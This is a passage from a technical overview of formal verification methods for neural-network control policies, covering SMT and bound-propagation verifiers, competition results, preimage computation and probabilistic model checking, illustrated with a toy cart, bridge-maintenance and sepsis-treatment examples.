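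They also derived a worst-case limit on the networks' chance of a collision. If the tree and the network disagree in a share ε of decisions, the chance that they disagree at least once in H steps is at most Hε, so the network's chance of a collision can exceed the tree's by at most Hε. With ε = 2.1% and H = 200, this comes to 4.2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. Even the 0.03% from the earlier example would add up to 6 percentage points, far more than the 1% collision risk Farooq and Iqbal would accept. They acknowledge that the limit is vacuous and that they verified an approximation of the networks, and they rely on the simulations to connect the two.

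They explain the close match in collision rates by where the tree and the network disagreed. Only 7% of the disagreements were in states where another drone was within two cells. But the disagreement rate in those states also depends on how common they are. If they make up 2% of all states, the tree and the network disagree in about 7% of them, more than three times the overall rate. Their share isn't reported, so it is unclear how well the trees imitate the networks where collisions are possible.

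### Networks with one rule per region

Tian and colleagues avoid the gap between surrogate and network by choosing the form of the policy before training. They divide the state space into a grid of regions. When a state enters the network, an added first layer replaces it with the limits of its region, so the rest of the network receives the same input throughout the region. The network then outputs the coefficients of a linear rule,

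a = b + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …,

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the actual state variables and a is a continuous action, such as a force. The coefficients can differ between regions, but within a region they are constant.

A program reads out the policy by feeding the network one state from each region and recording the coefficients. This took less than 0.05 seconds in all the reported experiments. The resulting list of rules is equivalent to the network by construction, so any result about the rules also holds for the network.

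With continuous actions, a requirement forbids a range of values instead of a named action. In one of Tian and colleagues' examples, two variables each run from −2 to 2, and the grid has four regions. Where both variables are negative, the trained rule is approximately

a = −0.166 − 1.744x₁ − 1.823x₂.

A linear rule reaches its largest value over a box at one of the corners. Here the largest value is about 6.97, at the corner where both variables are −2. The rule therefore meets a requirement that a never exceed 7 in this region but violates a limit of 6, with that corner as a counterexample. The calculation takes one multiplication and one addition per variable and requires no search through the network.

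The same idea works for policies that choose from a list of actions. If the network's only input is the region, it gives one action per region, and a program can read out the whole policy by querying the network once per region. Jia and Rinard's rounding has a similar effect, but they add it after training, whereas Tian and colleagues include the regions during training so the network can adapt to them.

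In their experiments, the restricted networks earned about as much reward as ordinary ones, and training for the pole task took 428 seconds instead of 404. The restriction helped most when the researchers calculated which states a policy can reach over many steps. This calculation took 151 seconds for the pole task, while two leading tools for ordinary networks stopped after 20 steps because their estimates had become too imprecise. For a simulated quadrotor with twelve state variables, the new method covered 15 steps in about 18 minutes, and the other tools ran out of time after two.

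The number of regions limits the method. The pole task needed 16 regions with linear rules, and 254 with a constant action in each region. The quadrotor needed only one region, with a single linear rule for each of its three controls. A task with twelve variables that needs a finer grid would be much harder. Splitting each variable's range in two gives 4,096 regions, and splitting it in ten gives 10¹², far too many to read out one at a time.

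## Checking a network over continuous states

A network that takes continuous measurements has infinitely many possible inputs, so no program can query them one by one. Tian and colleagues avoided this problem by training their networks on a fixed grid of regions. Most ordinary policy networks also divide their inputs into regions because of how they calculate their outputs, and a program can use these regions to check every state in a scope without listing them all.

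### One linear formula per region

Most policy networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z). It is active if z is positive and inactive otherwise. As long as the same units stay active, every score is a linear function of the input, because each active unit outputs its weighted sum and the rest output zero.

Suppose the cart can measure its gap exactly. At speed 1, let x be a gap between 0 and 1, and let the network have two hidden units:

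h₁ = ReLU(2x − 1) and h₂ = ReLU(1 − 2x).

The score for braking minus the score for accelerating is 1.5 − h₁ − h₂, and the score for holding is always far lower than either. A violation is a gap at which this difference is 0 or less.

Below x = 0.5, h₁ is 0 and the lead is 0.5 + 2x. Above 0.5, h₂ is 0 and the lead is 2.5 − 2x. The lead rises from 0.5 to 1.5 and falls back to 0.5, so the cart brakes at every gap in the range.

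Larger networks also divide the states into regions with flat sides. Within each region, the action scores are linear, so the boundary where two scores are equal is flat too. The complete mapping from states to actions is therefore a finite list of flat-sided regions, or polytopes, with one action each, even though it covers infinitely many states.

The list can be extremely long, because n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive. The network controlling the wheeled robot that Amir and colleagues studied has 32 hidden units, which allow about 4.3 billion combinations. Each ACAS Xu network has 300, which allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many combinations never occur (for example, h₁ and h₂ are never active together), but a large network still has far too many regions to write out.

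### Soundness and completeness

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines the two most important properties of a verification program. A program is sound if its answers are always correct, and complete if it always reaches an answer. One that returns "undecided" for every query is sound but useless. One that runs 10,000 random tests and reports a pass if none fails is complete but not sound.

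Completeness assumes unlimited time. Reluplex is sound and complete in theory, but it still ran out of time on φ7.

### Searching by cases

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. Simplex starts with provisional values for all variables and keeps correcting those that are out of bounds, until every condition holds or no correction can help. Simplex can't handle a ReLU directly, because a ReLU follows one of two formulas depending on its input. A solver could try both formulas for every unit, but with n units it might have to solve 2ⁿ linear problems.

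Katz and colleagues avoid most of this work by postponing the choice. They represent each unit by two variables, one for the sum and one for the output, and temporarily let the two be inconsistent. Reluplex fixes these inconsistencies during the search. It splits a unit into an active and an inactive case only when necessary, and backtracks if a case leads to a contradiction. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which applies the method to the convolutional networks common in image processing, notes that many problems need no splits.

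For the cart, the solver looks for a gap x between 0 and 1 where h₁ + h₂ ≥ 1.5. It might first try x = 0.5 with h₁ = h₂ = 0.75. These values satisfy the linear conditions, but both sums are 0 at x = 0.5, so both outputs should be 0 as well. Setting h₁ to 0 would require h₂ to be at least 1.5, and its sum never exceeds 1. The solver can then split on h₁:

- If h₁ is active, x is greater than 0.5. Then h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 1.
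- If h₁ is inactive, x is at most 0.5. Then h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 1.

Neither case reaches 1.5, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and the requirement holds for every gap in the range. The solver checked two cases instead of four because each choice for h₁ also determined h₂.

The faulty network that passed the check at the grid points can use the same two units. Its lead is 2h₁ + 2h₂ − 1, which is negative between 0.25 and 0.75. The solver would return a gap in that range, such as 0.5, as a counterexample.

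Before Reluplex, dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Later solvers such as Marabou, an extension of Reluplex, and NeuralSAT build on the same idea. NeuralSAT also records any combination of active and inactive units that it finds to be impossible, then skips every later case that contains that combination. The survey by Marzari and colleagues lists both Marabou and NeuralSAT as sound and complete.

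Some of the original ACAS Xu checks took days, and a few never finished. The yearly verification competition now allows less than two minutes per check, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The competition checks φ1 to φ4 on all 45 networks, including the three that Katz and colleagues exempted from φ3 and φ4, so a violation of φ3 or φ4 in one of those three doesn't break the original requirement.

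### Why the worst case is hard

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. In the puzzle known as 3-SAT, each clause joins three conditions with "or", such as

x₁ or (not x₂) or x₃,

and the task is to choose true (1) or false (0) for each variable so that every clause holds. One ReLU can test this clause. ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) is 1 if x₁ and x₃ are false and x₂ is true, which is the only way to break the clause, and 0 in every other case. Adding up one such unit per clause gives the number of broken clauses.

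The network's inputs can take values between 0 and 1, which the puzzle doesn't allow. Two more units per variable can detect these values, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. The puzzle then has a solution exactly when some input makes both totals 0. A verifier that could always answer such queries quickly could solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which no known method can do.

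The competition includes 100 networks of this kind, with up to 100 variables each. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the networks are used to find bugs in the verifiers, since the organizers know in advance which puzzles have solutions.

Because the problem is NP-complete, doubling the size of a network can multiply the checking time by far more than two, and engineers can't rely on a verifier finishing. NP-completeness describes the worst case, so a particular policy may still be easy to check.

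### Bounding the lead

Another way to check a network is to calculate limits on its scores for a range of inputs at once. The simplest version passes intervals through the network. For x between 0 and 1, the sum 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and so does h₂. The lead 1.5 − h₁ − h₂ therefore lies between −0.5 and 1.5.

The true range always lies inside the calculated one, so there are three possible results:

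- If the lower bound is above 0, the bounds exclude the forbidden outputs, and every state in the range is safe.
- If the upper bound is 0 or less, the bounds lie wholly within the forbidden outputs, and every state in the range is a violation.
- Otherwise the bounds decide nothing.

The cart's bounds of −0.5 and 1.5 don't show whether the policy can take a forbidden action. The lower bound comes from treating h₁ and h₂ as if they could both be 1, which would require x to be 1 and 0 at the same time.

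Splitting the range at x = 0.5 solves the problem. On the left half, 2x − 1 is never positive, so h₁ is 0. There, h₂ is at most 1, so the lead is at least 0.5. On the right half, h₂ is 0 and the lead is again at least 0.5, so the requirement holds for the whole range.

A program can repeat such splits automatically, a procedure known as branch and bound:

```
todo = [scope]
while todo:
    box = todo.pop()
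    if lower_bound(box) > 0:
        continue
    x = centre(box)
    if lead(x) <= 0:
        return x
    todo = todo + split(box)
return "no violation"
```

Running the network at the centre of each box finds many violations long before the bounds could confirm them. For the faulty network, the bounds on the lead over the whole range are −1 and 3, which don't show whether there is a violation. But the lead at x = 0.5 is −1, which is a violation, so the program returns 0.5 immediately.

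Better bounds need fewer splits. Intervals lose track of the fact that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same x. A linear relaxation preserves this by bounding each unit with straight lines. If a unit's sum z can range from l to u, with l below 0 and u above it, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line is (z + 1)/2. This gives h₁ ≤ x and h₂ ≤ 1 − x, so their sum is at most 1 and the lead is at least 0.5. The program has proved the requirement without a single split.

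The verifier α,β-CROWN works this way. It adjusts each α to make the bounds as tight as possible, and the β refers to a technique for including the conditions of earlier splits in the bounds. It runs on graphics processors for speed. It can split on a unit as well as on an input, treating the unit as active in one case and inactive in the other. Once every unit in a region is fixed, the network is linear there and a linear program can settle the question exactly. The short program above lacks this step, so it isn't complete. It keeps splitting forever if the lead touches 0 at a single point that is never the centre of a box.

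With more than two actions, the program can bound each permitted action's lead over the forbidden action separately. Within each box, one permitted action must stay ahead throughout, but that action can differ between boxes.

### The verifier competition

In the 2025 competition, each tool received 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. These are the results for the main group of benchmarks:

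| Tool | Queries solved | Wrong answers | Wrong answers with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 1,439 | 55 | 437 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |

A result also counts as wrong if a program reports a violation without supplying a counterexample. α,β-CROWN solved the most queries and gave no wrong results. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues note in *Clip-and-Verify* that it won the competition every year from 2021 to 2025. They sped it up by using linear bounds to remove the parts of a region that it has already proved safe.

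It won again in July 2026, ahead of Vibecheck and PyRAT among 13 tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

Many of the benchmarks are image classifiers, so the ranking may not carry over to small policy networks, but the survey's own comparison on policies supports it. Many tools took similar amounts of time on the aircraft property φ1, but on policies for other tasks the bound-propagation tools outperformed the exact solvers as the number of queries grew. The survey lists PyRAT and nnenum as sound only, while their developers describe both as complete for ReLU networks.

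### Rounding errors in a proof

The last column of the table comes from a second evaluation, in which the organizers accepted counterexamples that missed the conditions by no more than a millionth. They allowed this margin because some counterexamples worked on one computer and failed on another. The change added 433 wrong answers. In each case, one tool had reported a proof that no violation existed, and another had found an input within a millionth of being a violation.

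Not all 433 proofs are necessarily mistaken. Ladner and colleagues point out that a requirement can hold exactly but fail once a tolerance relaxes its conditions, so a tool that reports a proof and one that reports a counterexample could both be right. In 2026 the organizers therefore required a counterexample's input to satisfy the scope exactly, and they calculated its output with one fixed version of the software. If the output misses the condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that reported a proof. The fixed software also rounds its results, so the verdict in a borderline case can still depend on the machine.

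Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the result of exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they contain the result that the deployed machine computes, whatever its precision and order of operations. Szász and colleagues prove that for interval analysis and its variants, theoretical soundness doesn't guarantee practical soundness, and argue that practical soundness takes much more computation. Researchers are still working on the gap between the two, for example in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

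Engineers can have the verifier prove that a policy has the same margin for rounding errors that they would require in a table. The cart's lead of at least 0.5 leaves plenty of room for these errors, but a lead of one millionth might not. When the verifier reports a counterexample, the engineers should run it on the cart's own hardware.

### From an action back to its states

A counterexample is a single state where the network chooses a forbidden action. To repair the policy, it helps to know the size and location of the whole faulty region. A program can work backward from the action to compute all the states in the scope where the network chooses it. This set is the action's preimage.

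Zhang and colleagues' program, also called PREMAP, approximates it by combining linear bounds with splits. For the faulty network, it looks for gaps where 1 − 2h₁ − 2h₂ ≥ 0. Over the whole range, the linear bounds h₁ ≤ x and h₂ ≤ 1 − x give this expression a lower bound of only −1, which identifies no violations. After a split at x = 0.5, the expression is exactly 4x − 1 on the left and 3 − 4x on the right. It is at least 0 from 0.25 to 0.5 on the left and from 0.5 to 0.75 on the right, so the complete violating region is 0.25 to 0.75.

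On a larger network, the result is usually approximate. PREMAP can compute an under-approximation, which contains only violations but may miss some, or an over-approximation, which contains every violation but may include harmless states. The policy meets the requirement if the over-approximation is empty, and fails if the under-approximation contains any states. For the first network, whose lead is always at least 0.5, linear bounds immediately give an empty over-approximation.

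### Counting is harder than finding

Computing the region exactly is harder than looking for one violation because the program can't stop when it finds one. In the worst case, it has to go through every region where the network is linear.

The 3-SAT networks show how hard this can be. Each solution of the puzzle corresponds to one input that makes both totals 0, so a program that found all of these inputs could count the puzzle's solutions. Problems at least as hard as this kind of counting are called #P-hard ("#" means "number of"). Counting can be hard even when finding one solution is easy. If every clause has only two conditions, a computer can quickly find a solution or show that there is none, but nobody knows a fast way to count the solutions.

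### Comparing four programs

The survey reproduces a comparison of programs that compute such regions. It comes from *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025), which introduced RF-ProVe, a method based on random sampling, and compared it with an exact method, with PREMAP, and with ε-ProVe, an earlier sampling method. VCAS is a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with nine advisories. In CartPole the policy balances a pole, in LunarLander it lands a spacecraft, and in Dubin's rejoin it steers an aircraft into formation with another.

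| Task | Method | Regions | Coverage | Error | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 |
| CartPole | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0% | 32.4 |
| CartPole | ε-ProVe | 72 | 76.5% | 0.27% | 2 |
| CartPole | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 |
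| LunarLander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85.4 |
| LunarLander | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12.2 |
| LunarLander | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 |
| Dubin's rejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 |
| Dubin's rejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 |
| Dubin's rejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 |

Coverage is the share of the true region that the program found. Error is the share of the returned region that lies outside the true region. The faulty network's violating region runs from 0.25 to 0.75. If a program returned the range from 0.3 to 0.76, it would have found 0.45 of the region's 0.5 width, so its coverage would be 90%. Of the 0.46 it returned, 0.01 would be harmless, for an error of about 2%.

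The coverage figures mostly reflect targets the researchers set in advance, which were 90% for VCAS and Dubin's rejoin and 75% for the other two tasks. A program that reached about 75% might therefore have been able to find more. Programs missed the target only in Dubin's rejoin, where PREMAP fell short after almost eleven minutes and ε-ProVe ran into memory problems. The exact method took an hour and three quarters on VCAS, and the researchers didn't run it on the other tasks because their networks are too large for it.

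RF-ProVe was slower than ε-ProVe on CartPole and LunarLander. Its short list of regions, which engineers can read more easily, is a more consistent advantage than its speed.

The survey describes the table as covering unsafe regions, but the experiments only located the states where the network chooses a given action. For VCAS, that action was the first of the nine advisories. The table is good evidence of how fast the programs run, but it doesn't measure how dangerous these policies are.

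### What the samples guarantee

RF-ProVe starts by running the network on 20,000 random states from the scope and noting where it chooses the action in question. It then trains many small decision trees on these examples and collects the leaves in which every example has that action. A leaf's box may look uniform only because it contains few examples. The program therefore draws n new states from the box and keeps the box only if the network chooses the action in all of them. The number of samples is

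n = ln δ / ln R.

Marzari, Bicego and colleagues chose R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, which gives 1,379 samples. If less than 99.5% of a box belonged to the region, the chance of all 1,379 samples falling in the region would be below 0.995¹³⁷⁹, or about 0.1%.

The extra samples matter. Without them, the error on LunarLander rose from 0.3% to 3.54%, and the number of boxes from 42 to 190.

The 0.1% chance of error applies to each box separately, so with hundreds of boxes the chance that at least one is worse than the guarantee allows can be considerable. This is easy to fix by taking more samples. For 1,000 candidate boxes, about 2,760 samples each would bring the chance of any such mistake below 0.1%. If a leaf already contains enough training examples, the program accepts it without new samples. This also weakens the guarantee, because the leaf's limits were chosen to make those same examples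 agree.

A region with a small error is useful for debugging. Engineers can pick any state in it, run the network and almost certainly see the fault. They can also see which measurements the faulty states share, which may suggest what was missing from training.

But states outside the region may also violate the requirement. With a coverage of 90.5%, almost a tenth of the violations lie there. RF-ProVe can also return nothing when violations exist, because its 20,000 initial samples may all miss them. If violations make up one part in 100,000 of the scope, the chance of this is 82%. PREMAP's under-approximations can miss violations too, despite their error of 0%. Only an empty over-approximation, or a sound verifier that finds no violation, shows that the requirement holds.

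Random samples from the whole scope can still give an upper limit on the share of violations in it, as with the 10,000 states in the previous section. The survey also describes PT-LiRPA, which combines sampling with linear bounds to put an upper limit on the probability of an unsafe action when the input is uncertain. Unlike some earlier methods, it doesn't assume a particular kind of sensor noise.

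The cart may spend much of its operating time in a small share of the scope. If the violations lie on its usual route, it could choose the forbidden action on every run.

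## Restricting the check to states the policy reaches

The cart's policy accelerates at (1,2), which the requirement forbids, but a run from (3,0) visits only (3,0), (2,1), (1,1) and (1,0). These four are the cart's reachable states, meaning the states that can occur when the policy runs from the permitted starting states. Because (1,2) isn't among them, a cart that starts at (3,0) never takes the forbidden action.

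Marzari and colleagues call a check of this second kind multi-step. Unlike a step-wise check, it examines the policy and its environment together.

### What the cart's route depends on

Checking each table entry shows that the policy never drives the cart into (1,2) from any other state, so this violation can occur only if a run begins there. The engineers don't expect a run to begin in that state, but one would if the cart's software restarted while the cart was rolling at speed 2 with one free cell ahead.

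The route also depends on the dynamics. In the model, accelerating raises the speed by one. Suppose the real track slopes downhill, and accelerating from a standstill occasionally raises the speed by two. When this happens at (3,0), the cart moves two cells to (1,2), where it accelerates into the obstacle.

A single disturbance can have the same effect. A cart that starts at (3,2) normally brakes to speed 1 and reaches (2,1). If its brakes fail for one step, it keeps speed 2 and arrives at (1,2).

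A step-wise check doesn't need any of these assumptions, because it covers every state in the scope however the cart got there. Its result still holds if the track or the starting positions change. But it also reports faults that may never matter in operation.

### Building the induced chain

COOL-MC, the verification tool that Gross and colleagues introduced, finds the reachable states by following the policy through a model of the environment. For each state and action, the model gives the possible next states and their probabilities. In outline, the program works like this:

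```
todo = [start]
chain = {}
while todo:
    s = todo.pop()
    if s in chain:
        continue
    a = policy(s)
    label[s] = a
    chain[s] = successors(s, a)
    todo = todo + states(chain[s])
```

The checker queries the policy in the starting state, adds every state that can follow the chosen action, and repeats this for each new state until no new states appear. Because the policy fixes the action in each state, only the environment's randomness remains, and the result is called the induced Markov chain. Like a complete readout, this method works for a network of any size or type.

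Suppose that on the sloping track, accelerating from a standstill raises the speed by two in 1% of cases. Starting from (3,0), the program builds this chain:

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| (3,0) | A | (2,1) with 99%, (1,2) with 1% |
| (2,1) | H | (1,1) |
| (1,1) | B | (1,0) |
| (1,0) | H | (1,0) |
| (1,2) | A | Collision |

COOL-MC passes the chain to Storm, a probabilistic model checker, which calculates how likely a run is to have a given property. Let x(s) be the probability of ever reaching a target state from s. Then x(s) is 1 if s is a target, and otherwise

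x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′),

where P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ and the sum runs over all next states. For states that have no path to a target, x is 0. Setting these values first matters at (1,0), where the cart stays forever and the equation only says that x equals itself. With (1,2) as the target, x is 0 at (2,1), (1,1) and (1,0), so x(3,0) = 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. The cart has a 1% chance of reaching the faulty entry.

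How much smaller the chain is than the full model depends on the environment. These are some of the examples that Gross and colleagues report:

| Environment | States, full model | States, chain | Transitions, full model | Transitions, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market | 14,760 | 130 | 89,506 | 377 |
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 39,608 | 507 |
| Crazy Climber | 57,344 | 8,193 | 499,712 | 32,772 |
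| James Bond | 172,032 | 159,744 | 3,182,592 | 1,105,920 |
| Collision avoidance | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 118,595,768 | 29,256,683 |

In the collision-avoidance task, an agent has to avoid two obstacles on a grid of 100 squares. There are 100³, or one million, ways to place the agent and both obstacles, and the chain seems to contain all of them. Restricting the check to reachable states therefore removes almost no states, but fixing the actions still removes three quarters of the transitions. This was enough to make the check possible, whereas Storm ran out of memory on the full model.

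Building this chain took 52 minutes, and checking it took less than four minutes. On a grid of 144 squares, the chain had almost three million states. The program built it in just under two hours, but the check then failed.

### Attaching the action to the state

A Markov chain contains states and probabilities but no actions. To ask about a forbidden action, engineers need to put the action back, which COOL-MC does by attaching a label to each state with the name of the action the policy takes there. The model can also label states by their properties, for example "near" for every state with d ≤ 1. The cart's requirement then becomes

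P(◊ (near ∧ accelerate)) = 0,

where ◊ means "at some point in the run" and ∧ means "and". In words, the probability of ever being in the scope and taking the forbidden action is zero. The notation comes from probabilistic computation tree logic, a standard language for such queries.

Both labels must apply to the same state. A query that separately checks whether the cart is ever near the obstacle and whether the cart ever accelerates would report a violation on the normal route, because the cart accelerates at (3,0) and is near the obstacle two steps later.

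On the level track, the probability is 0 and the policy passes. On the slope, it is 0.01 and the policy fails. The policy would also fail if the 1% were 0.001% or 20%, because the probability is above zero if any path leads to the violation. To check a "never" requirement, engineers therefore need to list every next state that can occur, but they don't need to know how likely each one is. If they leave out a rare one, such as the jump to speed 2, a policy that should fail can pass.

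### Three bridges over twenty years

Gross applied this method to the policy that plans maintenance for three bridges. All three start in good condition or better (grades 7 to 9), and the plan covers 20 years. The full model has 156,579 states and about 51 million transitions. The chain used to check whether a bridge ever fails has 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions, and building and checking it took 51 seconds.

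| Event within 20 years | Probability | States in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| A bridge fails (grade 0) | 3.55% | 27,856 |
| A bridge becomes critical (grade 2 or lower) | 11.9% | 13,766 |
| A bridge becomes poor | 36.2% | 5,174 |
| The budget reaches zero | About 1 in 850,000 | 27,033 |

This model was still small enough for Storm to search all possible policies, and the lowest attainable probability of each of the four events was 0%. Bridge failures are therefore avoidable in the model, and the 3.55% comes from the trained policy's decisions.

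The chains differ in size because the program doesn't expand states that are irrelevant to the query. For example, a poor bridge is enough to answer the third question, so the program doesn't expand states beyond that point. Engineers therefore need to be careful when reusing a chain built for one query to answer another. A search for neglected bridges on the chain with 5,174 states would miss most of what happens after a bridge becomes poor, when neglect matters most.

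Gross also labelled each of the 27,856 states with the policy's action. The most common choice, in 33.6% of states, was minor maintenance on bridges 1 and 2 and major maintenance on bridge 3. Major maintenance on all three came second with 9.0%, and major maintenance on bridges 1 and 2 and none on bridge 3 came third with 4.1%. The policy chose maintenance on at least one bridge in every state.

If engineers had forbidden doing nothing on all three bridges, the policy's choices would pass the check. But as Gross describes them, the labels record what the policy chose, and the simulator replaces any choice the budget can't cover with doing nothing on all three bridges. The most common choice costs 4 units, so the budget of 10 units covers it only twice in a four-year cycle. The study doesn't report how often the simulator made this replacement. The tiny probability of an empty budget doesn't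 show that replacements were rare, because a budget with 2 units left isn't empty but still can't cover a choice that costs 4. A check of what the bridges actually receive needs labels that record the executed action.

The requirement that a bridge in serious condition must never go without maintenance needs a query for each bridge. For bridge 3 it would be

P(◊ (grade of bridge 3 ≤ 3 ∧ nothing for bridge 3)) = 0.

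Gross doesn't report this query, but another of his results suggests it would be worth running. He measured how strongly the network's output responds to small changes in each of its seven inputs. In the 1,796 states where bridge 3 was in serious condition or worse and the other two were at least fair, the condition of bridge 3 ranked only sixth. The year and the position in the budget cycle had the most influence.

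Gross took the deterioration rates for the middle grades from an earlier study and made up the others, so the 3.55% isn't an estimate for real bridges. The answers to "never" queries depend on which changes the model allows, not on these rates. In the model, an untreated bridge drops by at most one grade a year. If a real bridge can drop several grades at once, it can reach states that the chain doesn't contain. Gross mentions the 2024 collapse of the Carola Bridge in Dresden as a reminder that a bridge can fail without warning.

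The 20-year limit is another assumption. Gross altered the network's input so that the year always appeared to be one of the last four, and the probability of failure rose to 7.5%. He attributes this to the reward, which favors spending less on maintenance near the end because failures after year 20 aren't penalized. The chain also stops at year 20, so the check doesn't count those failures, although real bridges would enter year 21 in whatever condition the policy had left them.

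### Treating sepsis

For a policy that treats sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, Gross used a model based on the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients. The model has 716 states, each representing a group of similar patients, plus one artificial starting state. Each of the 25 actions pairs one of five doses of intravenous fluid with one of five doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

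Fixing the policy's actions reduced the number of transitions from 112,821 to 35,045, but all 717 states remained reachable. Any violation that a step-wise check found in this model could therefore occur in a run, so restricting the check to reachable states would not eliminate any.

The labels show that an action the policy chooses in few states can still affect many patients. The policy gives the highest dose of both treatments in only 2.8% of states, or about 20 of them, but 10.3% of patients reach one of these states at some point. If doctors wanted to forbid this combination, engineers would need the count of states to know how many entries to change, and the share of patients to know how many the fault affects. The policy also gives the highest dose of fluid without vasopressors in 20.4% of states, and 54.1% of patients receive this treatment at least once.

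Gross suggests, for example, asking how likely the policy is to withhold vasopressors from a patient with low blood pressure. The query would combine the label for low blood pressure with the five actions that include no vasopressor. Gross calculated that under every possible policy, at least 52.7% of patients reach a state with low blood pressure, which he defines as the lowest quarter of the values. A policy therefore could not satisfy a ban on withholding vasopressors in these states just by keeping patients out of them, and would have to choose a permitted action there.

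The policy's overall result doesn't settle this question. Its patients survive with a probability of 87.51%, the highest any policy can achieve in the model (the lowest is 63.3%). Yet in 93.4% of states, the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours influenced the policy's choice more than any other input. Gross warns that a policy relying on past doses may work badly for patients whose condition doesn't match their dosing history in the same way.

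These results also depend on the model. Each state represents a group of patients by their average, and the records date from 2001 to 2012. The benchmark's developers say nobody should use it to guide medical practice.

### A table that passes and a cart that crashes

So far, looking at reachable states has made the cart's policy seem safer than the step-wise check suggested. It can also do the opposite. Suppose the engineers retrain the cart's network. The new policy brakes at (1,2), as they wanted, but it now accelerates at (2,1), where the old one held:

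| Gap | v = 0 | v = 1 | v = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 3 | A | H | B |
| d = 2 | A | A | B |
| d = 1 | H | B | B |
| d = 0 | H | B | B |

None of the six entries in the two bottom rows is an A, so the policy meets the requirement everywhere. But from (3,0) the cart accelerates to (2,1) and then to (0,2), where even braking can't prevent a collision.

The decision that causes the collision comes at a gap of 2, which is outside the scope, so no step-wise check of this requirement could find it, however exact the readout. A query for the probability of ever colliding would find it, because the chain's only path from (3,0) ends in a collision.

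### Working backwards from the collision

The engineers' rule failed because they guessed which actions were dangerous. They know the dynamics, so they can calculate the dangerous actions instead, starting from the collision.

The first step is to list the nine combinations of state and action that cause a collision on the next step. The cart collides if its new speed exceeds the gap. With no gap left, this happens if it accelerates from a standstill, does not brake at speed 1, or takes any action at speed 2. With a gap of 1, it happens if the cart accelerates at speed 1 or does not brake at speed 2.

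In (0,2), all three actions are on the list, so a cart that enters this state will collide. The engineers also have to forbid every action that leads there. The cart enters (0,2) only from a gap of 2 with a new speed of 2, which adds three pairs to the list: accelerating at (2,1), and holding or accelerating at (2,2). Every state except (0,2) still has at least one permitted action, so the calculation ends here.

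The complete list has twelve pairs:

| Gap | v = 0 | v = 1 | v = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 3 | – | – | – |
| d = 2 | – | A | H, A |
| d = 1 | – | A | H, A |
| d = 0 | A | H, A | B, H, A |

The hand-written rule forbids six pairs, and five of them are on this list. The sixth, accelerating at (1,0), is harmless because the cart can still stop. The rule misses seven pairs. Three of them, braking or holding at (0,2) and holding at (0,1), occur when the gap is already gone. The other four are holding at (1,2), accelerating at (2,1), and holding or accelerating at (2,2).

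No policy can obey the new rule at (0,2), where it forbids everything. The engineers have to remove that state from the scope and make sure that no run starts there. What remains is two requirements of the usual form:

- In (0,0), (1,1) and (2,1), never accelerate.
- In (0,1), (1,2) and (2,2), never hold or accelerate.

A policy that meets both requirements never collides from any of the eleven remaining starting states, because each permitted action avoids a collision on the next step and leads to another of the eleven states. The engineers can therefore prove safety for entire runs by checking the two requirements one step at a time, without building a chain. The original policy fails this check at (1,2), and the retrained one at (2,1).

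The rule is also no stricter than necessary, since each of the twelve pairs leads to a collision within two steps. For any model with finitely many states, a program can calculate such a rule as follows:

```
doomed = {collision}
repeat:
    forbidden = all pairs (s, a) that can lead to a doomed state
    add to doomed every state whose actions are all forbidden
until no state is added
```

When the environment is random, "can lead" covers every next state with nonzero probability. On the sloping track, accelerating from a standstill may produce a speed of 2. Accelerating at (1,0) can then cause a collision, and accelerating at (2,0) can take the cart to (0,2), so the list grows from twelve pairs to fourteen. The hand-written ban on accelerating at (1,0) is therefore necessary on this track. Accelerating at (3,0) remains permitted because a cart that reaches (1,2) can still brake twice and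 stop.

This calculation would also produce a usable rule for the bridges. The lowest attainable probability of failure in the model is 0%, so there is always a sequence of decisions that avoids failure, however the bridges deteriorate.

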